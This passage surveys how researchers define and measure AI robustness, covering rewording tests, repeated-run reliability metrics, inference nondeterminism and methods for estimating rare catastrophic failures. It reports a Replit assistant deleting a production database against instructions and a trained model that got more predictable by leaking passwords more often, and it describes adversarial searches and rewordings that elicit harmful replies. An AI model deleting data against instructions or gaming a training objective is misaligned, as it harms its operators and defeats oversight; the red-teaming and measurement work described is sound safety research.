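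*MAWILE* (2026) tests LLM judges with rewordings that should not change their verdicts and deliberately worsened answers that should. On MT-Bench, a set of chat conversations, Gemma 3 4B changed its verdict after harmless rewording least often, in 2.4 to 2.8% of cases, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so most often, in about 12%. Yet DeepSeek-V4-Flash was the most accurate of the three judges and the best at noticing worsened answers, while Gemma 3 4B was the worst at both. Stability under rewording was therefore a poor basis for choosing a judge on MT-Bench. The other two datasets did not show this pattern, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash was the most stable judge on both.

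Defenders of the view can accept all this and test whether answers change when they should as well as whether they stay the same when they should. The idea dates back to at least 2020 in NLP. CheckList, a method by Ribeiro and others for testing language software, includes tests in which the answer must stay the same and tests in which it must change in a stated direction. Contrast sets, by Gardner and others, are small, meaningful edits of test questions that usually change the correct answer. HELM, a broad 2022 benchmark from Stanford University, used contrast sets to measure what it called equivariance, alongside invariance to typos and similar noise.

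*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) edits a mathematics problem in two ways. The first edit changes a single number so that the old answer becomes wrong, and the score is the share of replies that still give the old answer. The second paraphrases the problem without changing the answer, and the score is ordinary accuracy. A model that has merely memorised the problem does well on the paraphrase and badly when the number changes.

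The airline can build such pairs from its own rules. The husband's rewording should get the same answer as his wife's question, and a version in which they booked 23 hours ago should get the opposite answer. The chatbot gets credit only if it answers all three correctly.

Tests of whether a model changes its output when it should are harder to standardise than tests of rewording. *MAWILE* used two different models to write its edits. Switching between them changed the flip rate under harmless rewording by half a point on average, but changed the share of worsened answers that the judges caught by 7.5 points. Whoever writes the test decides how much worse an answer has to be before a judge should notice, so two suppliers who report this figure for their chatbots may have set very different tasks.

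## Robustness as success every time

Some researchers call a model robust only if it succeeds every time on tasks it is able to do. They usually call this property reliability, and the case for it comes from engineers whose machines must not fail. A chatbot can answer every rewording of a question correctly and still lack this property if it gives a wrong answer once when asked the same question ten times.

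### The argument from engineering

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) holds AI agents to the standards of aircraft, nuclear reactors and cars. An agent is a model that acts through software, for instance by cancelling a booking, instead of only writing replies. Developers usually report an agent's average success rate on a benchmark, but safety regulators require more of a machine than a good average. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires flight-critical software to run deterministically, so that the same input always produces the same output. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets mandatory response times for digital computers in reactors.

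An average can't show whether a system meets a requirement every time. Suppose a reactor's shutdown computer responds in a tenth of a second 96% of the time and takes ten seconds the other 4%. Its average response time is about half a second, which doesn't reveal the ten-second delays.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that how reliable an AI agent must be depends on how closely people supervise it. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant if a person checks its work. Coding assistants have spread widely despite their mistakes because programmers review their output before using it. Nobody reviews the refund chatbot's replies before customers see them, and a 90% average isn't enough for the airline to decide whether it can leave the chatbot unsupervised.

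Long tasks make the problem worse because small error rates compound (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). An agent that gets each step right 97% of the time, with independent errors that it can't repair, has slightly less than an even chance of completing a 23-step task.

### Robustness as one part of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into four parts, with twelve measures in all. The examples in the last column come from the airline.

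| Part | Meaning | What they measure | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The agent behaves the same way when someone repeats a task | Variation in success, in the actions taken and in the time and money used | One identical run in ten goes wrong |
| Robustness | Performance holds up when conditions change | Accuracy with broken tools, altered data formats or paraphrased instructions, relative to ordinary accuracy | The husband's rewording gets a different verdict |
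| Predictability | The agent's confidence shows when it is likely to fail | How well stated confidence matches actual success | The chatbot is 95% confident in a rule it invented |
| Safety | Failures do limited harm | How often the agent breaks rules, and how badly | The chatbot cancels a booking unasked |

Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness narrowly, as accuracy under changed conditions divided by ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. An agent that succeeds on 40% of tasks under both ordinary and changed conditions therefore gets a perfect score. Other researchers use "robustness" to mean what Rabanser and colleagues call consistency. *E-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate software products, describes even the top models as "non-robust" because they often solve a task in one attempt and fail it in another.

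Consistency also covers how an agent reaches its result. An agent may reach the right refund decision by a different route each time, which makes its work harder to audit. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that this variety can be welcome in creative work, so they let users leave consistency of route out of the score. They exclude safety from the overall average because averaging would hide rare but severe failures.

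### Counting successes in repeated runs

Researchers who test code-writing models often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. It suits programming because automatic tests can pick out the attempt that works. Customer service has no such filter, so *τ-bench* introduced pass^k, the chance that all $k$ attempts succeed. If $p_t$ is the model's chance of succeeding on task $t$ in one attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

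$$\text{pass@}k=\mathbb{E}_t\big[1-(1-p_t)^k\big],\qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k=\mathbb{E}_t\big[p_t^{\,k}\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_t$ is the average over tasks.

Testers don't know $p_t$, so they run each task $n$ times and count the successes, $c_t$. The estimate of pass^k is

$$\mathbb{E}_t\left[\binom{c_t}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right].$$

The denominator is the number of ways to choose $k$ of the $n$ runs, and the numerator is the number of those choices that contain only successes. If a model succeeds in five of six runs, there are 15 ways to choose four runs, and five of them leave out the failure, so the estimate of pass^4 is 1/3. Raising 5/6 to the fourth power would instead give 0.48. This method overestimates pass^4 on average, because a success rate that is too high by chance raises the fourth power more than one that is too low by the same amount reduces it.

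Rabanser and colleagues measure outcome consistency instead, which is the average over tasks of

$$(2p_t-1)^2 = 1-4p_t(1-p_t).$$

The term $p_t(1-p_t)$ is the variance of the outcome of a single attempt, which either succeeds or fails. It is largest, at 0.25, when a model succeeds half the time, which gives an outcome consistency of 0. If the model always succeeds or always fails at a task, the outcome consistency is 1. Romanou and colleagues averaged the same variance over wordings to get the prompt part of brittleness.

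Suppose model A succeeds 90% of the time on every task, while model B always succeeds on 90% of the tasks and never on the rest.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| pass@4 | 0.9999 | 0.9 |
| pass^4 | 0.656 | 0.9 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.64 | 1 |

Which model is better depends on whether anyone can check the answers. With a checker, model A is better, because four attempts almost always include a success and the checker can discard the failures. Without one, the airline would probably prefer model B, because it could test each type of request once and send the types that model B gets wrong to staff. Model A could fail on any type of request. The two models are equally risky for a customer who asks one question once and doesn't know whether model B can handle it.

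Real agents fall between these extremes. In *τ-bench*'s retail tasks, gpt-4o, the best of the twelve models in the original 2024 experiments, succeeded about 61% of the time in a single attempt, but its pass^8 was under 25%. On *E-Bench* in July 2026, Kimi-K3 averaged 74% over three attempts per task, succeeding at least once on 88% of tasks but every time on only 59%. GPT-5.5 succeeded at least once on 83% and every time on 58%, so both models had mixed results on at least a quarter of the tasks.

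### Why identical runs differ

Identical prompts often get different replies even at temperature zero, where the software always chooses the top-ranked token. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, at temperature zero if the model allowed that setting, and agents still succeeded in some runs of a task and failed in others.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces the differences to rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. If a computer adds 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracts $10^{20}$, rounding removes the 0.1 and the answer is 0. If it first subtracts $10^{20}$ from $10^{20}$ and then adds 0.1, the answer is 0.1.

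Thinking Machines Lab repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor and got exactly the same result each time. The variation between runs therefore had to have a different cause from the popular explanation, which was that the processor's many cores finish in an unpredictable order and so change the order of the additions.

A model can answer the same question differently depending on how many other people are using the server. To save time, the server groups requests from different users into a batch and processes them together. The size of the batch affects how the software splits long sums between cores, and so the order in which it adds the numbers. The same question can therefore produce slightly different token scores at busy and quiet times. This usually doesn't matter, but if two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one scores higher,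 and everything the model writes afterwards builds on that token.

Thinking Machines Lab gave a large Qwen3 model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". After the lab rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 replies were identical.

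The fix slows the model down. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% after adding the fix to SGLang, a program for running language models. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the number or version of the graphics processors can also alter the replies. The problem was worse for models that write out their reasoning first, because an early rounding difference can change all the reasoning that follows.

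In the Feynman example both continuations are true, so replies can differ without either being wrong. A deterministic server doesn't make a model more accurate. It gives each exact text a fixed answer, right or wrong, so outcome consistency rises to 1 and pass^k equals accuracy. But customers seldom send exactly the same text. If model A ran on such a server, one customer might always get the right answer, while another who added a comma might always get the wrong one.

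A useful reliability test needs some variation in the input. In *τ-bench*, a second language model simulates the customer. The agent ran at temperature zero and the customer at temperature one, so the same request led to a somewhat different conversation each time. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) adds deliberate perturbations and tool faults, which *τ-bench* lacks.

Answers can also change from day to day. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Its report *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes a handful of clear inconsistencies among the answers to 22 questions. Rounding is only one possible cause, since companies also update their chatbots over such a period.

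### Humanity's First Exam

In November 2026, Google researchers released a benchmark to measure how consistently models succeed on elementary tasks (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, *Humanity's First Exam*, 2026). It combines repeated runs with small variations of the question. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks the model to count those in front that have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

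The benchmark has 544 prompts in 136 families. Each family has a seed question and three variants, which change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic. Rojas reports that 79 families include images and 57 are text only. The models had to answer without searching the web or running code.

Kelly and colleagues drew up a list of 23 basic skills from blunders by language models that people had shared on social media. They then wrote new seed questions, each of which had to test a single skill and be easy to explain, easy for people to solve and surprising for a leading model to get wrong. They tried each seed four times on each of five models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7) and kept only the seeds that at least one model got wrong at least once. This left 321 seeds, and the final benchmark uses 136 of them, covering 20 skills.

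Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. On a single attempt (pass@1), the top five answered 96 to 98% of prompts correctly. All five scored 100% on family pass@4, which measures whether a model can solve a family at least once. On family pass^4, which requires success every time, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% on a single attempt and 92.4% on family pass^4. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5% on family pass^4, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest model scored 18.6%.

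According to Faisal, "family pass^4" requires 16 correct answers, four for each of four prompts, though the name could suggest only one for each. Techkoll's *Ingen av 18 AI-modeller svarade rätt varje gång i nytt Deepmind-test* (2026) also cites a report that even leading models fail to give 16 correct answers in a row.

Astra's errors cluster in a few families, which makes it more like model B than model A. If it had a 97.8% chance of getting each answer right, independently of the others, it would get sixteen out of sixteen only 70% of the time. Random errors would therefore have caused at least one wrong answer in about 41 of the 136 families, but Astra's shortfall amounts to only about ten. Assuming four answers per family instead of sixteen would hide this clustering, because random errors would then produce a score of 91.5%, almost exactly Astra's real score.

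The same holds for the top five as a group. If errors were independent, single-attempt scores of 96 to 98% would give family scores of 52 to 72%, well below the actual average of 85.8%. Single-attempt accuracy does hide failures, as Kelly and colleagues argue, but most of the hidden failures are in a few families.

Family pass^4 doesn't show how a model fails within a family, because the model loses credit whether it always misses one variant or occasionally misses all four. The perfect scores on family pass@4 help only a little. If one correct answer anywhere in the family is enough for credit, a model could score 100% without ever solving some of the variants.

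Errors of visual perception made up 73% of all wrong answers. Rojas adds that 31% of wrong answers came from misjudging a position, direction or path in an image, and 23% from miscounting objects. We would expect some of this imbalance, because 58% of the benchmark's prompts include images. But the models got image prompts wrong about twice as often as text prompts, or more. More reasoning before answering also helped much less with images than with text and symbols.

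### Questions chosen because a model failed them

Every seed had caused an error in at least one of the five models, so the scores don't show how often models fail on easy questions in general. An airline can't conclude from Astra's 92.4% that one in thirteen types of simple request will cause errors. The filter also let in some questions by luck. A seed that all five models answer correctly 99% of the time still has an 18% chance of producing at least one error in twenty attempts.

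The choice of models for the filter may also have affected the ranking. Two of the filter models were from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, so questions that are hard for Gemini or Claude models had more chances to be included. OpenAI's Astra came first. This could be a coincidence, but small differences between companies deserve little weight.

The filter is easier to defend if the purpose is to find weaknesses. Questions that every model always answers correctly can't reveal differences in reliability. The selection also didn't use newer models such as Astra, so their errors are new evidence that these weaknesses persist.

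People might not pass the same test, even if its questions are "easy for humans". At least three of four human raters answered each seed in the final set correctly, but Faisal reports that the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the best models. Someone with that accuracy and independent errors would get sixteen answers in a row right only 21% of the time. The real figure is probably higher, since people's errors are likely to cluster too.

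### How much of pass^k is just accuracy

If a model passes some tasks on only some attempts, its pass^k falls as $k$ grows, so a low score may reflect ordinary inaccuracy. For a model with accuracy $a$, pass^k is between $a^k$ and $a$. Model A scores $a^k$ because its failures are spread evenly over the tasks, and model B scores $a$ because it fails the same tasks every time. Comparing a score with these limits shows how much information pass^k adds beyond accuracy.

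| Model and test | Accuracy | Successes required | Score if errors were evenly spread | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o, *τ-bench* retail | 61% | 8 | 2% | Under 25% |
| Kimi-K3, *E-Bench* | 74% | 3 | 40% | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Humanity's First Exam | 97.8% | 16 | 70% | 92.4% |

For Humanity's First Exam, the fourth column is a point of comparison, not a true lower limit, because the prompts within a family differ. A model that always failed one of the four variants in every family and passed the other three would have 75% accuracy and a family pass^4 of zero.

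Kimi-K3 is slightly closer to its upper limit than to its lower one. Its score of 59% therefore reflects both tasks it can't do and tasks it gets right only sometimes. More training might teach it the tasks it can't do. For the tasks it sometimes gets right, the airline could run the agent several times and have a person choose among the results.

Kelly and colleagues also report the gap between family pass@4 and family pass^4, which runs from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points across the 18 models. The gap adds little information beyond family pass^4 itself. In the twelve models they compared directly, family pass@4 was always between 98.5% and 100%, so the gap is almost exactly 100 minus family pass^4.

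Pass^k is still useful. It measures the chance that all $k$ customers with the same problem get the right answer, and that chance falls as $k$ grows, whatever the reason. But it is a mistake to treat the fall as evidence of erratic behaviour without first working out what accuracy alone would predict.

### Failing the same way every time

Outcome consistency has the opposite weakness, since a model that fails every task every time scores a perfect 1. The score can also fall as a model improves. A model that succeeds 10% of the time on every task scores 0.64, the same as model A, but if its success rate rises to 50%, its score falls to 0. When a model's success rate is the same on every task, its accuracy completely determines its outcome consistency, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of accuracy.

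Outcome consistency reasonably gives some credit for consistent failure, because an operator can plan around it. If the airline knows that the chatbot always gets bereavement fares wrong, it can send questions about them to staff. But the score doesn't identify which tasks fail, so the airline has to find that out first. As with Freiesleben and Grote's definition of robustness, the score means little without a measure of the model's baseline performance.

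Errors in the test can also cause consistent failure. A reliable agent would fail every time on a task with a wrong answer key, which would lower its pass^k but leave its outcome consistency at 1. Rabanser and colleagues cite a 2025 review that found errors in 24 of *τ-bench*'s 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. They used only the other 26 tasks.

Outcome consistency also depends on the number of runs. With a single run per task, every model scores 1, because there is nothing to compare. With five runs, a model that succeeds half the time should score 0 but gets 0.2 on average, because chance makes some tasks look more one-sided than they are. Rabanser and colleagues corrected their calculation after readers found a mistake in an earlier version of the paper, so scores from the two versions may not be comparable.

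No number of runs can show that a model succeeds every time. To be 95% confident that the chatbot fails less than once in a thousand attempts at one kind of request, the airline would need about 3,000 independent runs without a failure. At *τ-bench*'s 2024 cost of 61 cents per conversation, that comes to about $1,800 for each kind of request, and the airline would have to repeat the runs for each new version of the model.

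## Robustness as the absence of catastrophic failures

An AI system can succeed on nearly every run and still make one mistake that later successes can't make up for. Rabanser and colleagues cite an incident in which an assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database, which holds the live data a business runs on, despite instructions not to. Researchers who worry most about such cases call a model robust only if it never fails catastrophically.

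### When a good average is no comfort

Suppose the airline's chatbot saves $4 per conversation, and one conversation in 10,000 ends in an unrequested cancellation that costs $600 to put right. The cancellations cost an average of 6 cents per conversation, so the airline still saves $3.94. But this calculation works only if the failure has a price and the airline can survive it. If a failure kills someone or wipes the only copy of the bookings, the savings from other conversations can't undo the harm. In those cases, the airline should judge the chatbot by how often its worst failures happen and how bad they are.

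Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues make a broader version of this argument in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021). They want systems to withstand "Black Swans", rare, extreme events that past experience gives little warning of. They argue that companies have reasons to make a system partly robust but few to prepare it for events nobody has seen yet. They also say matching human performance wouldn't be enough, because the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19 overwhelmed institutions run by people. They suggest testing systems on simulated extreme events, as some other industries do.

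Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in the 2019 essay *Worst-case guarantees* that training should rule out unacceptable behaviour even on extremely rare inputs. He also proposed the experiment that became *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022). The paper's definition of a high-stakes setting includes a kind of failure that must never happen and a measure of average performance. Without the performance measure, a chatbot that refuses every request would count as ideal.

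The requirement that a model never fail catastrophically can't be taken literally if the model samples its replies. The sampling formula gives every token a probability above zero, so any reply is possible unless the software cuts off unlikely tokens. In practice, the requirement has to be a maximum acceptable rate of catastrophic failures.

### Probability times severity

Rabanser and colleagues measure an agent's risk with a classic formula from engineering:

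$$\text{risk}=P(\text{violation})\times\mathbb{E}[\text{severity}\mid\text{violation}].$$

A violation occurs when the agent breaks a rule during a task, such as by changing a booking without permission. An LLM judge finds the violations and rates the severity of each as 0.25, 0.5 or 1. A task's severity is the rating of its worst violation. The safety score is 1 minus the risk.

Averaging the safety score with the others could raise the overall score of an agent that does severe harm. Suppose an agent scores 0.8 on each of consistency, predictability and robustness, and does severe harm in 1% of its tasks. Its safety score is 0.99, so including it would raise the average from 0.8 to about 0.85. This is why Rabanser and colleagues keep safety separate, as a hard constraint.

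The formula is also an average, so it has a milder form of the same problem. An agent that breaks a minor rule in 4% of tasks and one that breaks a serious rule in 1% both have a risk of 0.01. The severity scale also stops at 1, only four times the mildest rating, so exposing one customer's address and deleting the whole database could get the same rating. Someone who defines robustness as the absence of catastrophic failures needs a severity scale with no maximum, or a separate limit on how often the worst failures may happen.

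### The failure rates that other industries accept

According to Rabanser and colleagues, the US Federal Aviation Administration's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. They also report that SIL 4, the strictest level in an international standard for industrial safety systems, requires a probability of dangerous failure below one in 100,000.

Safety integrity level 4 (SIL 4) sets different limits for equipment that acts only when something goes wrong, such as an emergency shutdown valve, and equipment that works continuously. The first kind must fail less than once in 10,000 demands, and the second less than once in 100 million hours. If the valve has to act once a year, the two limits are nearly the same, since 10,000 demands would take 10,000 years, or about 88 million hours.

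The choice of unit matters even more for a chatbot. If an airline treated each conversation as a demand, SIL 4 would allow almost one dangerous failure in 10,000 conversations. If it counted hours instead, and each conversation lasted six minutes, the limit would be one failure in a billion conversations. The hourly limit is the better comparison because a busy chatbot runs continuously. The aviation target would allow only one failure in ten billion conversations.

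### Why clean tests prove so little

Suppose a model fails with probability $p$ on each independent trial. The chance that testers see no failures in $n$ trials is

$$(1-p)^n\approx e^{-pn}.$$

The probability of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials, about $e^{-pn}$ for a small failure rate $p$, falls to 5% when $pn=\ln 20\approx 3$. After $n$ trials without a failure, testers can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

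The table extends the earlier estimate for the airline's chatbot, at 61 cents per conversation, to rarer failures. The last column assumes that the failure rate equals the limit and that people use the model ten million times a day.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Cost | Failures per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $1,800 | 10,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | $1.8 million | 10 |
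| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | $1.8 billion | 1 every 100 days |

*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) reaches the same figure of three billion for ordinary software. A single failure in three million trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 1 to about 1.6 in a million, so the testers would have to run more trials.

Current safety tests are much smaller than this. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a model with a true harm rate of one in 1,000 has a 73% chance of a perfect score on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests. The largest test it reviewed has 2,100 prompts, and a perfect score there only shows that the rate is below about one in 700. Rabanser and colleagues ran 26 *τ-bench* tasks five times each. Even if all 130 conversations had been independent and free of violations, the true violation rate could still have been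 as high as 2.3%.

Most tests also check only one reply per prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open-weight models on the StrongREJECT requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its top-ranked token, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. When it was sampled 10,000 times per request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%.

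Some of these could be false alarms by the LLM judge. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply for 63% of the requests. Olmo's result suggests that the judge errs less often than that. If it errs equally often on every model, false alarms can explain at most 18 of Llama's 74 points.

Multiplying a failure rate by the number of uses is a first approximation that treats uses as independent and conditions as fixed, according to *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026). The result also depends on whether testers count only harmful replies, or also gibberish and failures to refuse. Attackers seek out a model's rare failures, so a rate measured on ordinary use doesn't apply to them.

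### Searching for failures and training on them

Developers can look for rare failures instead of waiting for them to occur. In adversarial training, people or programs search for inputs that make a model fail, and developers add those inputs to its training data.

Ziegler and colleagues studied catastrophic failures in a task where they would do no real harm. A language model read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote a fourth, which was not allowed to introduce an injury to any character. A second model, the classifier, scored each proposed sentence for injury and blocked it if the score was too high. A catastrophic failure was an injury that the classifier let through.

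After training the classifier on ordinary examples, Ziegler and colleagues attacked it in three rounds and retrained it after each. In the first round, contractors wrote examples by hand that the classifier got wrong. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased those examples. In the third, contractors used a tool for highlighting the words that most influenced the classifier and suggesting replacements.

| Measure | Before adversarial training | After |
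|---|---|---|
| Time to find a failure by hand | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Injuries missed in ordinary examples | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |

The failures also became less blatant, according to one researcher who rated a small sample. The original classifier passed a scene in which a character looks at a friend's hand and says, "It's your only one!" The worst sampled failure of the final classifier only implied that a character's father had died.

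But the number of missed injuries didn't change, and the test was too small to detect a modest improvement. Two misses in 2,447 are consistent with any miss rate from about 0.01% to 0.3%. Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge that random sampling is a very inefficient way to measure such a reliable classifier.

They also attribute much of the reliability to a strict threshold. The classifier blocked anything it scored above 0.18%, and so rejected about a quarter of harmless examples. This hardly affected the quality of the stories because the generator could write another sentence. The same strictness would be a bigger problem for an airline if its chatbot had to pass a quarter of ordinary requests to staff.

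Adversarial training works to the extent that the search covers the failures that will happen in deployment. Training on the early rounds of attacks made later attacks harder, so some of the protection carried over. But when the researchers used the tool themselves, with different tactics from the contractors, they found more blatant failures. The search also requires someone who can recognise a catastrophic output by reading it, which is easy when a story includes a broken arm but harder when a computer program has a hidden flaw.

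### Extrapolating from the worst of a small sample

Another approach is to measure how close a model comes to failing on each test input, then predict how it will behave on a much larger number of inputs. A query that gets a safe reply once might get a harmful one on the thousandth attempt. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance of a harmful reply the query's elicitation probability, $p$. Even if no test query produces a harmful reply, some will have a higher $p$ than others.

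The forecast takes four steps.

1. Estimate $p$ for each test query.
2. Convert it to a score, $\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises as $p$ rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, $\ln S(\psi)\approx a\psi+b$, where $S(\psi)$ is the share of queries that score above $\psi$.
4. Extend the line to find the score that one query in $n$ exceeds, $-(\ln n+b)/a$, and convert it back to a probability.

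If one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least $10^{-4}$, then the size of the exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, as the queries become ten times rarer. The method assumes that it will keep shrinking by a third with each further tenfold increase in rarity.

| One query in | Elicitation probability of at least | Source |
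|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to predict rare floods. According to the theory, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three distributions under fairly general conditions. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution.

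They tested the method on Claude models from 2024, using requests for instructions on how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50, and 72% were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. When they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is dangerous because it understates the risk.

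For most of these tests, $p$ was the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but leaves out every other wording of the same instructions. A smaller experiment sampled whole replies and checked them for a telltale keyword. In that experiment, the method correctly predicted whether any query's probability would exceed one half in 75% of cases.

The forecast assumes that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Even when they do, a small test can miss a rare kind of query. If five in every thousand customers ask about bereavement fares, a test of 100 questions has a 61% chance of including none on that topic. The line then describes only the other questions, but about 50 of every 10,000 customers will ask about bereavement fares.

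In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, which they chose to show a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

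The analysis splits the forecast's error into noise and error that depends on the model. Noise affects every model and tends to make the forecast too high. The model-dependent error makes the forecast too low if the scores curve upwards instead of following a straight line, or if deployment contains a risky kind of input that the test lacked. A better formula cannot fix the second problem if a model's behaviour on common inputs reveals little about its behaviour on rare ones.

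Schwarzer and Niekum therefore changed the model so that the forecast would be accurate. They repeatedly split a set of prompts into a small "test" set and a large "deployment" set, and trained the model to reduce the forecast's error. One experiment used prompts designed to make a small model reveal a password. Training reduced the forecast's squared error about 60-fold on new passwords and made leaks far less likely.

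In an early version, though, the model became more predictable by becoming worse, and its highest leak probability rose from about 11% to over 50%. Schwarzer and Niekum prevented this by blocking training signals that would raise a prompt's risk. On the toxic WildChat prompts, a gentler version of the training reduced the squared error by a factor of about three. They trained models of at most 8 billion parameters, and the training needs many example inputs similar to those in deployment.

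### Making rare replies common, then correcting for it

Jones and colleagues used a fixed sentence because measuring the chance of any harmful reply takes so many samples. Angell and colleagues reduce the number with importance sampling. They make an unsafe copy of a model by adding a vector to its internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, which pushes it towards harmful replies. They draw replies from this copy and give each harmful one the weight

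$$\frac{\text{probability of the reply under the real model}}{\text{probability of the reply under the unsafe copy}}.$$

The average of these weights, counting harmless replies as zero, estimates the real model's chance of a harmful reply. For example, if a harmful reply is 1,000 times as likely under the copy as under the real model, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure.

This method gave about the same estimates as ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It can estimate a probability of around one in 10,000 from 500 replies. It also produces much smaller estimates, such as five in a trillion for one request to the model Phi-4, but 10,000 ordinary samples are too few to confirm an estimate that small.

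Rewording a request can make a harmful reply far more likely. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 rewordings of each request. For one request, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful reply rose from about one in a million to 19% under the worst rewording. A safety estimate based on a single wording is therefore a poor guide to what users will see.

Angell and colleagues then used estimates for 30% of the rewordings to predict the highest risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every request in the second group also had a version in the first. Predicting the risk for new customer requests would be a harder test. The method also needs an LLM judge that recognises every kind of harm and access to the model's weights, which an airline that rents a closed model doesn't have.

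### Estimating tiny probabilities from a model's internals

Importance sampling still has to produce examples of the failure. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) asked whether a model's activations could be used to estimate the probability of a failure that nobody has seen.

The experiments used tiny models with one, two or four layers, and fed them random strings of tokens, such as hexadecimal characters or fragments of Python code. A model "failed" when it ranked a chosen token first. The tokens were chosen so that this happened between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs. The true rates were found by running each model about 4.3 billion times on each kind of input, but each estimation method was allowed only 65,536 runs.

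Two of the methods used importance sampling, searching for inputs that triggered the token and then correcting the estimate for the bias this search introduced. A third, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, recorded the model's activations on ordinary inputs and split each record into two parts. Combining the first part of every record with the second part of every other turned 65,536 records into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate was the share of these that would trigger the token. This calculation is valid if the two parts are independent, but the method only ensures that they are uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition.

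The searches gave the best estimates, but Wu and Hilton remain interested in activations because some failures are nearly impossible to find by searching. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code from which nobody can work back to the input. The probability of a given code is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random, even though finding an input that produces it is practically impossible.

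*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) complicates Wu and Hilton's ranking of the methods. For the rarest tokens, the searches often found no triggering input and estimated the probability as zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted every method's results with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice.

Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, a one-in-a-million event can be the last of six steps that each have a one-in-ten chance given the step before. The method moves through the space of activations towards the failure, estimates the chance of each step and multiplies these chances together. Its estimates were less biased than those from recombined activations, but more scattered.

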